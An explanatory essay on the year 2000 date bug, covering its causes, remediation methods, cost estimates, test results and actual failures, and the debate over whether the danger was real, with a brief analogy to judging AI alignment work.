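# The Year 2000 Problem and Judging How Hard a Problem Was After It Has Been Dealt With

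## What was the year 2000 problem, and how was it repaired?

The year 2000 problem, also called Y2K or the millennium bug, was the risk that software storing years as two digits would misread 2000 as 1900. From the 1960s programmers routinely wrote years this way, with 1985 as 85, and by the 1990s banks, hospitals, power companies and governments all depended on such programs. In the second half of that decade organisations around the world searched their systems for the fault, repaired or replaced what they found, and tested the result. This work, known in the trade as remediation, cost an estimated 300 billion dollars or more. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have disputed ever since whether the repair averted serious harm or the danger had been small all along.

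### The fault

Programmers originally used two-digit years to save space. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, calls this a sensible decision for the 1960s, when data was often kept on 80-column punched cards and computer storage was very expensive. (Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K services for several years, so he knew the work firsthand and had a stake in its reputation.) Leaving out the "19" saved ten of the 80 columns in a record with five dates. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that as a young programmer he had been proud of saving space this way and had never imagined the programs would last more than a few years.

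Programmers kept using two-digit years after storage became cheap, partly because new programs had to exchange data with old ones. Standards also allowed the practice. In *New Initials, Old Issues*, the historian Zachary Loeb (2026) points to a 1968 US federal standard and a 1971 American national standard that let programmers record a date in six digits, two of them for the year. Both came with qualifications, and the federal one allowed four-digit years where data spanned more than one century.

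Suppose that in 1997 a shop's terminal checks a payment card that expires in 2000. The terminal stores the expiry year as 00 and the current year as 97, and it refuses any card whose expiry year is smaller than the current year. Since 0 is smaller than 97, it refuses a card with three years left to run. With four digits the same rule gives the right answer, because 2000 is not smaller than 1997. Subtraction also fails with two digits, because 00 minus 97 is −97, which makes the card look 97 years out of date. According to Thomas, Visa encountered this error and, as a stopgap, asked its member banks to stop issuing cards that expired in 00.

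A program could fail years before 2000, on the first day it handled a date in 2000 or later. For a card valid for three years, that meant 1997, and for a thirty-year mortgage it could have meant 1970.

Programs also miscalculated ages. Loeb gives the example of someone born in 1950. In 1999, a program using two-digit years correctly computes their age as 99 − 50 = 49, but a year later it computes 00 − 50 = −50. Some programs would carry on because nothing important depended on the result, others would treat −50 as valid and fill databases with wrong figures, and others would stop. According to Loeb, it was next to impossible to predict how a given system would respond, and that is a large part of why the repair took so much searching.

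Several related faults came along with the main one:

- **Leap years.** A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, unless it is divisible by 100, unless it is also divisible by 400. A programmer who knew only the first clause got 2000 right. One who knew the first two got it wrong, and the program had no 29 February that year.
- **Special values.** Programmers often put 99 in the year field to mark the last record in a file, or 00 to mark a record that the program should ignore. Real dates in 1999 and 2000 then collided with the markers.
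- **PC clocks.** In many personal computers a battery-driven chip advanced only the last two digits of the year, while a separate memory location held the century and stayed at 19. DOS, the operating system of the time, accepted no year before 1980, so a machine that started up believing it was 1900 reset itself to a date in 1980. Many such machines needed someone to set the date once, after which they ran correctly.

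Embedded systems were harder to judge. These are small computers built into equipment such as lifts, pumps and factory controllers, and many of them kept a date only to measure elapsed time. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Commerce Department, describes how they could fail. A device subtracts a start time from an end time to calculate, for example, a pump's flow rate. If it is running as the year turns from 99 to 00, it computes an enormous or negative interval. If it is off at that moment, both readings fall in the same century and it may keep working. Two identical pumps could therefore behave differently, and an engineer could not tell from the outside whether a chip held a date.

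### Warnings and institutions

Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, noticed the ambiguity of two-digit years in 1958 while working on genealogical software. He spent the next two decades trying to interest programmers, IBM and the US government in the problem, with little success. The first published warning that Loeb finds is Bemer's 1971 article on the new date standards, which advised "extreme caution" with two-digit years. In 1979 Bemer wrote plainly that programs might fail in 2000.

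Some financial firms started repairs early because they handled dates far in the future. The New York Stock Exchange had finished its repairs by the end of 1996, after spending seven years and 30 million dollars on them. Most organisations had barely started. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, had brought the problem to a wider audience in 1993 with *Doomsday 2000*, a three-page article in the trade press. But in a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations, which Thomas cites, 70 per cent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 per cent of senior managers. Only 8 per cent of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

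According to Thomas, this changed partly because of a run of early failures and partly because of the accountants. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that auditors could not sign off the accounts without proof that critical systems would survive the date change, which put the matter in front of boards of directors. In January 1997 the British standards body, BSI, issued a short set of compliance rules that contracts and auditors could refer to. The rules required that no current date interrupt operation, that functions behave the same way before, during and after 2000, that the century be either explicit or derivable by an unambiguous rule, and that 2000 be treated as a leap year.

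Governments then set up national programmes. Britain created Taskforce 2000 in 1996 to raise awareness, and then the better-funded Action 2000, whose budget grew from 1 million to 17 million pounds. Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland had their own bodies, and in the United States John Koskinen chaired a President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. In December 1998 the United Nations and the World Bank brought together the Y2K officials of more than 120 countries, who asked for a body to coordinate them. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) opened in February 1999 with World Bank money. It passed information among coordinators in over 170 countries, and planned to disband within weeks of publishing its final report in February 2000. The center left the repairs to others and, by its own description, made the people doing them more efficient.

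### The repair, step by step

Every project began with an **inventory**, a list of everything that might contain a date. This was hard to compile. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Software was also poorly documented. Thomas once addressed 60 departmental IT directors from one large British group and found that none of them was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had made corrections in private copies and left without recording them.

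The next step was **evaluation**, which meant finding the dates in the code and deciding which of them mattered. Very little of the code needed to change. ADTmag's *Y2K The cost of test* (2001) gives a rule of thumb for COBOL, the language of most business software. Out of 1,000 lines, about 500 carry out operations, about 30 of those involve dates, and about three need modification under the cheaper of the two main repair methods. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) reports that a Gartner client checked some 55 million lines and found roughly a million date routines, three-quarters of which might need repair. Good tools made it much easier to find the lines that mattered. ADTmag's *Isuzu gets jump on Y2K threat* (2001) describes how one tool at the car maker's American arm narrowed the suspect code to 0.14 per cent of all lines, whereas a cruder one might have had staff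 fixing 4.5 per cent.

During evaluation, firms also identified the systems they could not operate without, and often left the rest until late. They chose to "fix on failure" for some equipment, repairing it only once it had gone wrong. Brown and Campbell cite a survey in which about 10 per cent of businesses did this with embedded chips. The approach made sense where a failure would be obvious and easy to reverse, but was not an option where a failure might be catastrophic.

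The third step was the **repair** itself, for which there were two main methods.

*Date expansion* turned every two-digit year into a four-digit one. Programmers changed the programs, files, databases and often the screens and printed forms, and coordinated these changes with every outside firm that exchanged data with them. If a bank started sending eight-digit dates to a customer whose software still expected six, every later field in the record would be shifted by two places. Thomas regards expansion as the best solution because it left no ambiguity, but it was costly and affected many systems at once.

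*Windowing* changed how programs read years without converting the stored data. The programmer chose a pivot year, say 20, and had the program add 2000 to any stored year below 20 and 1900 to any other. The card now passes because the program reads its expiry year, 00, as 2000 and the current year, 97, as 1997. Each change to the code was small and local.

But two digits can distinguish only a hundred years, whichever pivot is chosen. With a pivot of 20, the window runs from 1920 to 2019, so a pension system that used it would read a birth year of 1915 as 2015. Connected systems also had to use the same pivot. If one firm chose 20 and its supplier chose 50, the firm's system would read the stored year 30 as 1930, while the supplier's would read it as 2030.

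On 1 January 2020, any program that still used a pivot of 20 began reading the current year as 1920, unless somebody had moved the pivot or replaced the software in time. An invoice from the month before, still correctly read as December 2019, then appeared to be dated almost a century in the future. As with the original fault, the error could show earlier. A card issued in 2017 to expire in 2020 appeared to have expired 97 years before, as the 1997 card had. Some programmers avoided the deadline with a sliding window, which moves forward with the current date but still covers only a hundred years. In 2017 Thomas warned that no one knew how many windowed systems were still running.

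A firm could also replace a system instead of repairing it. Thomas says suppliers and consultants often recommended this because they made more profit from it. Buyers then asked for new features, the projects overran, and some reached the end of 1999 with their testing cut short.

Testing was the last step and one of the most expensive, and some experts put it at up to half of the total cost. Changing one line of code can break something else, and Brown and Campbell report that some specialists found 5 to 10 per cent of software still defective in some way after it had been repaired and extensively checked. The study found that, in general, search and testing together took most of the money, while the fixes were relatively cheap.

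### What it cost

In November 1999, Brown and Campbell estimated the total cost to the United States at about 100 billion dollars for 1995 to 2001, or about 365 dollars per resident, using methods they described as conservative. The market-research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) gave higher figures. ESJ's *The Y2K Drain* (1999) reports that in February 1999 IDC expected costs of 122 billion dollars for the United States and just under 300 billion worldwide. Computerworld's tenth-anniversary retrospective, *Y2K*, reports that by 2006 IDC estimated 134 billion for the United States, plus 13 billion for minor repairs in 2000 and 2001, and 308 billion worldwide.

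Thomas puts the worldwide cost at 300 to 500 billion dollars but adds that this range "is not well evidenced". The caution is justified, because the worldwide figures clustered around 300 billion come from one research firm, IDC, and so don't corroborate one another. The International Y2K Cooperation Center used a lower estimate of 200 billion, but it covered only the private sector. Gartner, another research firm, had first drawn attention to the cost with a forecast of 300 to 600 billion. Tech Monitor observed that IDC's total roughly matched the bottom of that range.

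The total is uncertain partly because it is unclear which spending to count. Many organisations used Y2K budgets to buy things they had wanted for years. A hospital group in New York spent 20 million dollars on preparation and retired 285 original IBM PC ATs, a model from the 1980s, in the process. It would have replaced those machines eventually, so it is debatable how much of their cost should be attributed to the date fault. An estimate of "over 300 billion" shows the scale of the spending but is too imprecise for a detailed comparison of cost and benefit.

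### Three things "difficult" can mean

Someone who asks how hard the year 2000 problem was may have any of three quantities in mind.

*Unmitigated harm* is the harm that would have followed had nobody acted. *Required effort* is the least work that would have prevented the harm, given the methods available. *Spent effort* is the work people did, whether or not it was needed.

One of these quantities can be high while another is low. A fault that threatens serious damage might take only an afternoon to fix, and people might spend billions on a fault that would have caused a few misprinted invoices. Much of the disagreement over Y2K comes from people using evidence about one quantity to argue that another was high or low.

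The effort needed to repair a fault can change greatly while the fault stays the same, as the price of year 2000 repairs shows. Thomas writes that in 1996 estimates ran at 1 to 2 dollars for each line of business mainframe code, and people expected more than 4 dollars by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead the price fell to a few cents, because automated tools became fast and accurate. For a company with 10 million lines, repair would cost 15 million dollars at 1.50 dollars a line, 40 million at the forecast price of 4 dollars, and half a million at 5 cents. The forecast cost is 80 times the final cost, although the code and the damage it would have done if left alone are the same.

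Thomas's passage on these prices follows the final report of the International Y2K Cooperation Center almost word for word, so the two count as one source. The starting price has good independent support. ADTmag reported that Isuzu's American project was paying about 1.20 dollars a line and that the price was falling. A model by the software-estimation firm QSM gave an expected 1.09 dollars, with a range from 36 cents to 3.19 dollars, and a guide for executives on InformIT used 1.50 dollars.

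Only the Center reports the final price of a few cents a line, which is about ten times lower than the bottom of QSM's range. According to Brown and Campbell, the railway company Union Pacific estimated that converting 12 million lines would take 200,000 working hours, or 60 lines an hour. At that rate, 1.50 dollars a line works out to 90 dollars an hour, a believable rate for a contractor, but 5 cents a line works out to 3 dollars an hour. The late price is therefore possible only where software did nearly all the work, and it probably left out much of the testing. National spending fell much less, from 32 billion dollars in 1998 to 29 billion in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says*. There is good evidence that the price fell, since IndustryWeek called the early tools "semi-automated at best" and better ones clearly followed, but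 not for exactly how far it fell.

The tools became cheap because early starters, mostly the countries and firms that depended most on computers, had paid to develop them. A company that began in 1999 needed little effort partly because of this earlier spending. Multiplying one latecomer's required effort by the number of companies would therefore understate the effort required of the whole world.

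Organisations also sometimes spent more than the fault required. Thomas recalls suppliers who forced customers into needless upgrades, in some cases by refusing to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock. Soon after the date change, IDC interviewed 10,000 companies in 17 countries and concluded that the world had overspent by between 66 and 76 billion dollars, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*. That is a little under a quarter of IDC's own figure for total spending. John Gantz, who led the study, blamed politicians, the media and consultants. He used the experience of countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam as his benchmark, so the estimate depends on whether that comparison is sound. Even by this estimate, about three-quarters of the money went on work that IDC considered necessary.

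There is no comparable figure for the harm that would have occurred without repairs. William Daley, the US Commerce Secretary, said of the 100 billion dollars that "the potential cost of not doing anything was far greater". Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999) quotes him but gives no estimate of that larger cost. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which had strong reasons to consider the threat serious, conceded that its full extent "will never be known", because people had dealt with the most critical parts of it in time.

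### The outcome, and why it settled so little

According to the same body, the date change passed without serious disruption to critical services in any country, although minor faults appeared in many places. Within days, relief had given way to derision, and critics called the whole thing a hoax. Uenuma (2019), in *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke*, notes that both those who had forecast disaster and those who had scoffed could claim that the result proved them right. Koskinen, who had spent that New Year's Eve on a plane to New York to show that flying was safe, told Uenuma that he would not have taken the flight if nobody had done anything about the problem.

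A similar dispute may arise over artificial intelligence. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. Developers are working on it now without knowing how much harm would follow if they didn't, or how little work would be enough. If AI comes to exceed people at most intellectual work and no catastrophe follows, some will cite that outcome as evidence that the effort worked, and others will cite it as evidence that alignment was never very hard.

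## What did testing find, and what failed anyway?

Nobody can rerun 1 January 2000 without the repairs, so anyone estimating the unmitigated harm has to start from individual faults. There are four kinds of evidence about them:

- A fault that engineers found by testing shows what one system would have done if they had left it alone. It doesn't show how quickly staff would have got the system going again.
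- A failure before 2000 shows what a date fault did in real use, at a time when such faults struck a few organisations at once.
- A failure after the date shows what the repairs missed, and so sets a minimum for the harm without them.
- A failure that a repair caused is a cost of the work. It would not have happened if nobody had acted.

### Setting the clocks forward

The simplest test was to set a system's clock to the end of 1999 and watch what happened. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down its assembly plant at Sterling Heights, Michigan, and turned the clocks to 31 December 1999. Thomas quotes the company's chairman, Robert Eaton, as saying that the security system shut down and would let nobody in or out, and that the time clocks stopped working, so Chrysler could not have paid its staff. The Christian Science Monitor's *Early birds fix the bug* reports that Hawaiian Electric's system "just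 stopped working" in a similar test. If the utility had done nothing, some customers might have lost power, and others might have received it at too high a frequency. As early as 1993, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*, a US missile warning system malfunctioned in the same kind of test.

Thomas lists more cases, but his sources vary in quality. The best documented case concerns Rapier, a British anti-aircraft missile. He cites a December 1998 report in The Times that the Ministry of Defence had admitted to a fault in the field equipment that activates the missiles, which would have made the system inoperable. The ministry had no obvious reason to invent a weakness in its own air defences, so the fault was very probably real. It would have caused harm only if someone had attacked before the army fixed it.

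The Swedish reactor is a weaker case, because Thomas took it from a website that collected Y2K reports and names neither the utility nor the reactor. In his account, a nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000 in mid-1998, and they failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. If the story is accurate, the fault would probably have interrupted the electricity supply without endangering anyone, since a reactor should shut down when its computers malfunction. Thomas took from the same website his claim that the US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering.

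Thomas's evidence about BP's oil platforms comes from his own consultants, who found an error that would have caused "significant disruption". He says BP told them that finding it justified the company's whole Y2K programme. He doesn't describe the error or the disruption, and the consultants vouching for the error's importance had been paid to look for it.

A clock test can also mislead, because jumping two and a half years ahead may make passes and licences appear to have expired when people would normally have renewed them by then. It is unclear from Eaton's remarks whether this explains some of what happened at Sterling Heights.

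### Three controllers out of 832

People repeat stories about alarming tests and forget the tests that found nothing, so learning how common the faults were requires a count of everything tested. The food company Kraft provided such a count, which the International Y2K Cooperation Center published in a 1999 advisory. Thomas quotes from that advisory.

Kraft tested 832 programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run production lines. About 10 per cent of them, or 83, had a function that used the date. Of those 83, 4 per cent had a fault that would have affected them in 2000. That is almost certainly three controllers, because no other whole number out of 83 rounds to 4 per cent. Three is about 0.4 per cent of the controllers Kraft tested.

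Official sources had led companies to expect far more. In February 1998 Britain's Action 2000 reported 1997 research in which about 5 per cent of embedded systems failed compliance tests. It gave 15 per cent as typical in manufacturing, and 50 to 80 per cent for "more sophisticated" systems. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a projection of 2 to 3 per cent from late 1998 and early 1999. Testing in the last quarter of 1999 lowered that projection to 0.001 per cent. The table applies each rate to Kraft's 832 controllers.

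| Source of the rate | Failure rate | Faulty controllers out of 832 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 2000, sophisticated systems | 50–80% | 416–666 |
| Action 2000, manufacturing | 15% | 125 |
| Action 2000, all embedded systems | 5% | 42 |
| Senate committee, earlier projection | 2–3% | 17–25 |
| Kraft's own tests | 0.4% | 3 |
| Senate committee, late-1999 tests | 0.001% | 0.008 |

If the manufacturing rate had applied to Kraft, the company would have found about 40 times as many faulty controllers as it did. One company's results can't represent all of industry, but they are consistent with the Senate committee's view that the early rates were much too high to predict actual trouble. Part of the gap may come from what counted as a failure, since a device that stamped the wrong year on a log could fail a compliance test and still do its job.

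The lowest figure doesn't fit Kraft either. At a rate of one in 100,000, the company would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding even one faulty controller. The most likely explanation is that the 0.001 per cent covers chips of every kind, most of which have no calendar. *Embedded Systems and Y2K* explains that the simplest clock in such a device is a quartz crystal driving a counter. The device uses a year only if the hardware or a program converts the count into a date. J. Greg Hanson, who led the US Air Force's 345-million-dollar Y2K programme, also told CIO that the clocks on many chips did not run on calendar time.

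A factory controller is much more likely to hold a date than the chip in a toaster, so a single failure rate for "embedded systems" means very little. Action 2000 estimated that the world had around 7 billion such systems. A failure rate of 5 per cent would mean 350 million faulty devices, while a rate of 0.001 per cent would mean 70,000.

Even a low fault rate could justify testing. Kraft classed every controller as critical, because a line that nobody could monitor might undercook or overcook food, and the company would have to destroy any food it could not vouch for. The Center's advisory also warned that controllers with a date fault tended to fail catastrophically, and that a backup of the same design would fail along with the first. Fixing Kraft's three faulty controllers after they failed might have been cheaper than testing 832, provided the three would just have stopped. Waiting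 would have been too risky if one of them would have kept running and undercooked food, and Kraft could not know how they would fail without testing.

By the end of 1999, according to E-Commerce Times, the Center expected many errors but only a "moderate" combined effect, partly because most infrastructure made limited use of digital controls.

### What failed before 2000

The most dramatic early failure came from a leap-year error, not from two-digit years. A control program at an aluminium smelter subtracted the day of the year from 366 and required a positive answer. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the answer was 0, and the whole system shut down. According to a lecture slide from the Mexican university ITAM, the melters lost temperature control and the damage came to more than a million New Zealand dollars.

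This smelter was almost certainly in New Zealand. The Center's advisory places it in Western Australia but calls it the New Zealand plant a few lines later. The slide also says New Zealand, and Adam Gifford identifies it in the New Zealand Herald as Comalco's smelter at Tiwai Point.

More importantly, the sources also disagree about what happened next. The advisory reports that staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the shutdown, switched to manual control and saved millions of dollars. Gifford says that the Tasmanian smelter crashed too. A companion slide also records a second crash, two hours after the first, which matches the time difference between the plants. The rescue probably didn't happen, though it would have been a good example of one plant's failure protecting another.

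Card payments provide better evidence about two-digit years. Visa estimated that in January 1997 about a tenth of its terminals, or 1.3 million outlets worldwide, could not handle a card expiring in 2000. It threatened to fine banks every month until they fixed the problem. Thomas puts the maximum fine at 10,000 pounds, but the figure in the article he quotes is 100,000.

On 29 December 1999, card terminals made by Racal and supplied by HSBC began rejecting valid cards across Britain because they looked four working days ahead when processing a sale, which took them into January 2000. The fault delayed thousands of retailers and their customers, and the retailers claimed to have lost 5 million dollars in sales. Some of the terminals were new, so a major bank was still supplying faulty equipment years after the industry had learned of the problem.

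### The argument from a quiet 1999

Sceptics pointed instead to how few of the early failures were serious. John Quiggin, an Australian economist who argued at the time that the danger was small, sets out their reasoning in *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?* Gartner had suggested that about 30 per cent of failures would occur before 2000. If so, every three failures before the date implied about seven from then on. As 1999 went by without serious incidents, the sceptics therefore predicted that almost nothing would happen, even to those who had done little to prepare.

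Early in 1999 Chris Barton, also in the New Zealand Herald, listed dates that year that worried specialists. They included 31 March, when many firms' accounts entered a financial year ending in 2000, and 9 September, because 9999 was another common end-of-data marker. On 22 August the week counter in the satellite navigation system GPS was due to return to zero. That date passed smoothly, which Quiggin counts as support for his view, though he agrees that engineers had been right to fix GPS beforehand.

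The sceptics made this prediction in advance and it came true, so their argument was a good forecast for the world as it stood in late 1999. It is a much weaker estimate of the harm that would have occurred without repairs, because organisations had been repairing their systems throughout and the failures of 1999 were those that remained. Some firms whose systems handled dates far ahead, such as the New York Stock Exchange, had finished years before.

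Staff also dealt with failures as they came up. In the summer of 1998, the contract system at Corning, a materials company, aborted when the company began entering contracts that expired in 2000. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the fault took several weeks to fix. Engineers dealt with a different date fault within hours. *Computer-Related Risks* describes how, on 1 November 1992, Tandem computers failed at 3 p.m. in New Zealand and disrupted the Westpac bank's cash machines and shop terminals. Similar trouble followed in each new time zone for the next four hours. By the end of that time, before it was afternoon in Europe, engineers had identified the bug and reported a fix.

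This reply also supports part of the sceptics' case. If staff could fix failures so quickly that few outsiders noticed, then waiting for a failure would have been good enough for many systems. Quiggin recommended that approach for everything except critical systems that depended on exact timing. The remaining disagreement is about whether repairs would have been as quick on 1 January 2000, with many failures arriving together and organisations competing for the same programmers. We can't tell from the early failures, because they arrived a few at a time.

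They are also a poor guide to factories and power stations. Most came from business software that handled future dates, such as contracts and card expiries. A controller that reads only the current date can't fail until the date arrives. The best evidence about that equipment comes from tests like Kraft's, and it favours the sceptics. Quiggin says nobody had been silly enough to make embedded devices depend critically on the date, and at Kraft only three of 832 did.

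### What the repairs missed

The most serious failure after the date happened at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, whose laboratory screened pregnant women from nine hospitals for the risk of Down's syndrome. The laboratory's program, written in 1988, started with the risk for the mother's age and adjusted it according to her blood tests. From January 2000 it got the age wrong. *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* (Herbert, 2000) reports that about 4,000 women took the test between 4 January and 24 May, and that 154 of them were told they were at low risk when they were at high risk. The hospital had told one woman that her risk was 1 in 570, then recalculated it as 1 in 150. Hospitals usually offered a diagnostic test once the risk reached a threshold between 1 in 300 and 1 in 200.

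Chozos reconstructs the episode from the official inquiry in *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*. Within two weeks, a senior nurse at another hospital noticed that too few high-risk results were coming back and rang the laboratory repeatedly in January. She could point to a patient whose age alone should have put her in the high-risk group. A member of staff asked the colleague who had tested the program for the year 2000, who said the testing had gone correctly, and the laboratory did not investigate further. A midwife at a third hospital later raised the same concern and eventually put it in writing. In May a technician corrected two dates of birth and saw the calculated risks did not change. When one of the program's original authors looked at the code, he found and fixed the fault in 37 minutes.

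Chozos gives 158 women, of whom two gave birth to children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, a news report on the same inquiry, gives 150 women, four births and two abortions. Chozos's births and abortions add up to four, so the newspaper may have mistaken the total number of affected pregnancies for the number of births. His figures are the better ones to use because he worked directly from the inquiry report.

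The Sheffield case shows that waiting to fix a program until it fails is risky because staff may not notice the failure. The repair took just over half an hour, but nobody made it for nearly five months because the program kept running and its results looked believable. Testing made the problem harder to notice, since staff trusted a program they thought had passed.

Most of the other failures were small. Thomas mentions a video shop that billed a customer in New York State $91,250 for a hundred years' rental, and a South Korean court that summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. Wind-shear warning systems failed at six American airports, and technicians restored the last of them in just over two hours. Nextgov's *Computers leap last hurdle* (2000) reports that on 29 February Bulgarian computers could not issue ten-year passports, because the expiry date would have been 29 February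 2010, which does not exist.

Some items on such lists sound worse than they were. Thomas includes 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, citing a news page that has since disappeared. The New Zealand Herald counted seven American reactors with minor faults, none in safety systems, and mentioned no shutdowns there. Thomas's figure may well be a count of reactors with any fault.

Other failures were never listed. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found hundreds of reported problems and no serious disruption, but pointed out that companies and countries had no incentive to report problems. Britain, Germany and Australia were among 32 countries that told the International Y2K Cooperation Center they had had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there.

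A low count of failures also partly reflects simple precautions. Umpleby, an academic who reviewed the result in early 2000, notes that operators had switched off a great deal of equipment for the rollover, and that some of it was vulnerable only at that moment. To protect that vulnerable equipment, operators only had to turn it off on New Year's Eve and on again in the morning.

### What the repairs broke

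The Pentagon could not process any data from its intelligence satellites for two and a half hours after midnight GMT. Thomas attributes this to a faulty Y2K repair. The fix for that repair then left only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days. The Senate committee also lists the degradation of a spy-satellite system, but doesn't give the cause in its summary.

Thomas blames another last-minute fix for flight delays along the American east coast. He was also an expert witness in a case about an Australian utility that had replaced its systems badly. The company could no longer collect direct debits or issue accurate bills, and the state government had to rescue it when it ran out of money. Few of the date failures on his list did as much damage. The repair work caused failures like these, so they should reduce the credit it gets for the quiet New Year, and they are not evidence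 of how dangerous the date fault was.

### How long would the trouble have lasted?

The tests and failures leave no reasonable doubt that important systems contained real faults. The Rapier admission, Visa's terminals and the Sheffield inquiry are enough to establish this without Thomas's weaker cases. The Conversation goes further and claims "ample evidence" that Y2K would have done much more damage if nobody had dealt with it, but it names no specific case.

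Without the repairs, the extra damage would have depended on how long each system stayed broken and how many others failed at the same time. People who did the work disagree about how bad it would have been. One veteran told CIO he could not recall a Y2K problem that took more than five minutes to fix, but he still thought the checking was necessary. If the two sides of a share trade had recorded different dates, he said, the trade would have been void, and a great many trades could have failed at once. Bill Roth, who had worked at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, thought little would have happened anyway beyond wrong birth dates and misdated cheques.

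The known repair times run from minutes in Sheffield to hours at the airports and weeks at Corning. They come from organisations that could give one fault their full attention while their suppliers, banks and telephone lines still worked. If nothing had been fixed in advance, many of them would have had several faults at once and partners in the same position. Repairs would then have taken longer, but the record of individual faults doesn't show how much longer.

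## What happened where little was repaired?

Some countries, schools and firms had repaired very little by the end of 1999. If the date fault threatened serious harm, they should have suffered it. They didn't, and sceptics base most of their case on this.

Sceptics usually name Italy, Russia and South Korea as countries that repaired little. In the United States, only 28 per cent of schools had compliant critical systems by September 1999, and about 1.5 million small firms did nothing. Yet the federal Small Business Administration received around 40 calls about computer problems on 3 January 2000, the first working day of the year, which was close to its average.

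### Two opposite forecasts

Officials had expected much worse. In September 1999 the US Senate's special committee reported that several countries important to the United States were "severely behind", as quoted in Metro Silicon Valley. Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005) recounts that on 8 November Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. The American and Australian governments announced plans to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some countries, and partly carried them out. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a press report from soon after the date change, says the US State Department issued a travel advisory for Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova. Paraguay's Y2K coordinator had said that his government would have to declare martial law.

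This pessimism was reasonable, because software projects that start late usually finish late. Umpleby cites research by the software engineer Barry Boehm, who found that the starting date mattered far more than a project's organisation, funding or management. His finding suggested that a country that began work in 1999 would miss the deadline.

Quiggin and a few other sceptics correctly predicted a quiet New Year everywhere, including in countries that had barely prepared. *Worldwide Y2k Rings In With No Major Glitches*, a news report from the day, says that Russian officials reported no problems at any of the country's 29 nuclear reactors and that Italy entered 2000 without major trouble. The only European fault Quiggin mentions, from an Australian government report, is that a Slovenian weekly magazine printed the wrong date.

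Both sides had committed themselves in advance, so this is better evidence than an example chosen afterwards. Officials in countries that repaired their systems predicted trouble abroad by the same reasoning that justified spending at home, which was that unrepaired computers would cause serious trouble. That reasoning failed abroad, where they could check it, so it probably exaggerated the danger at home too.

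Some officials had been calmer. From September 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center published three reports predicting few, if any, serious disruptions. It later found that national coordinators had almost always forecast their own countries' results better than outsiders, who had dismissed their assurances as self-serving. For example, outsiders worried about Russian gas supplies, but the Finnish gas company, which had no other source, publicly and correctly said the gas would keep flowing. The Australian Treasury was puzzled that anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risk, according to the Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

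### Quiggin's position

In a 2005 article in the peer-reviewed *Australian Journal of Public Administration*, Quiggin concludes that organisations wasted most of the money they spent specifically on Y2K, though the work prevented some relatively minor problems and had some useful side effects.

He argues that computers have always gone wrong, so organisations already know how to work around them. Where a failure would be intolerable, engineers install independent backups or make the equipment fail safely, as when the gates at a level crossing drop if the power fails. Date calculations are so prone to error that a competent designer would not let anything vital depend on them. A device that needed the right date would have failed the first time somebody changed its battery. Careless programs must have produced wrong dates in every leap year since the 1960s, and he infers from the lack of publicity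 that the results were too minor to report. He also expected failures to be spread over time, since accounting systems handle both past and future dates and many firms' financial year 2000 began in 1999.

Two of these arguments are weaker than they look. A pump controller that only measures elapsed time would run normally with the wrong date after a battery change, but it could still go wrong when its clock passed from 99 to 00. Leap-year errors were also not all minor, since one shut down an aluminium smelter in 1996.

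Quiggin would have repaired critical systems vigorously, monitored everything else, and fixed it only if it failed. He told readers of his blog 25 years later that he accepted Y2K was "a big deal" for programmers in big organisations with critical systems, and that the repair was a success. His own experience was on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no date-critical systems, where the recommended response included checking the microwave ovens.

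Quiggin explains the excess by the incentives managers faced. A manager who argued for waiting gained little if it worked and took the blame if it didn't, while a manager who repaired everything could credit the repairs for a quiet New Year. He thinks the threat of lawsuits made this worse and offers it as one reason why only English-speaking countries launched a large, systematic response.

Lawsuits may have pushed up American spending, but they don't explain spending elsewhere well. Sweden had the highest figure in the International Y2K Cooperation Center's comparison of national spending, and it must have had another reason. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem also cites analysts who believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per head as the United States.

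### How little is "little"?

Italy deserved its reputation for being late. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head, Enrico Bettinelli, estimated with months to go that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. But IDC put Italy's spending in 1999 at 2.5 billion dollars, or 97 dollars per telephone line, compared with 195 in the United States. Telephone lines are used here as a rough measure of how much equipment each country had.

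Italy therefore spent about half as much as the United States on this measure, which is still a substantial amount. The gap over the whole period was probably wider, because Italy was hurrying in 1999, when many American firms had already done years of work.

According to Quiggin, the Italians repaired only critical systems, which is close to the policy he recommends for everyone. Italy's quiet New Year is good evidence that this policy could work, but we can't infer from it what would have happened to a country that ignored the fault.

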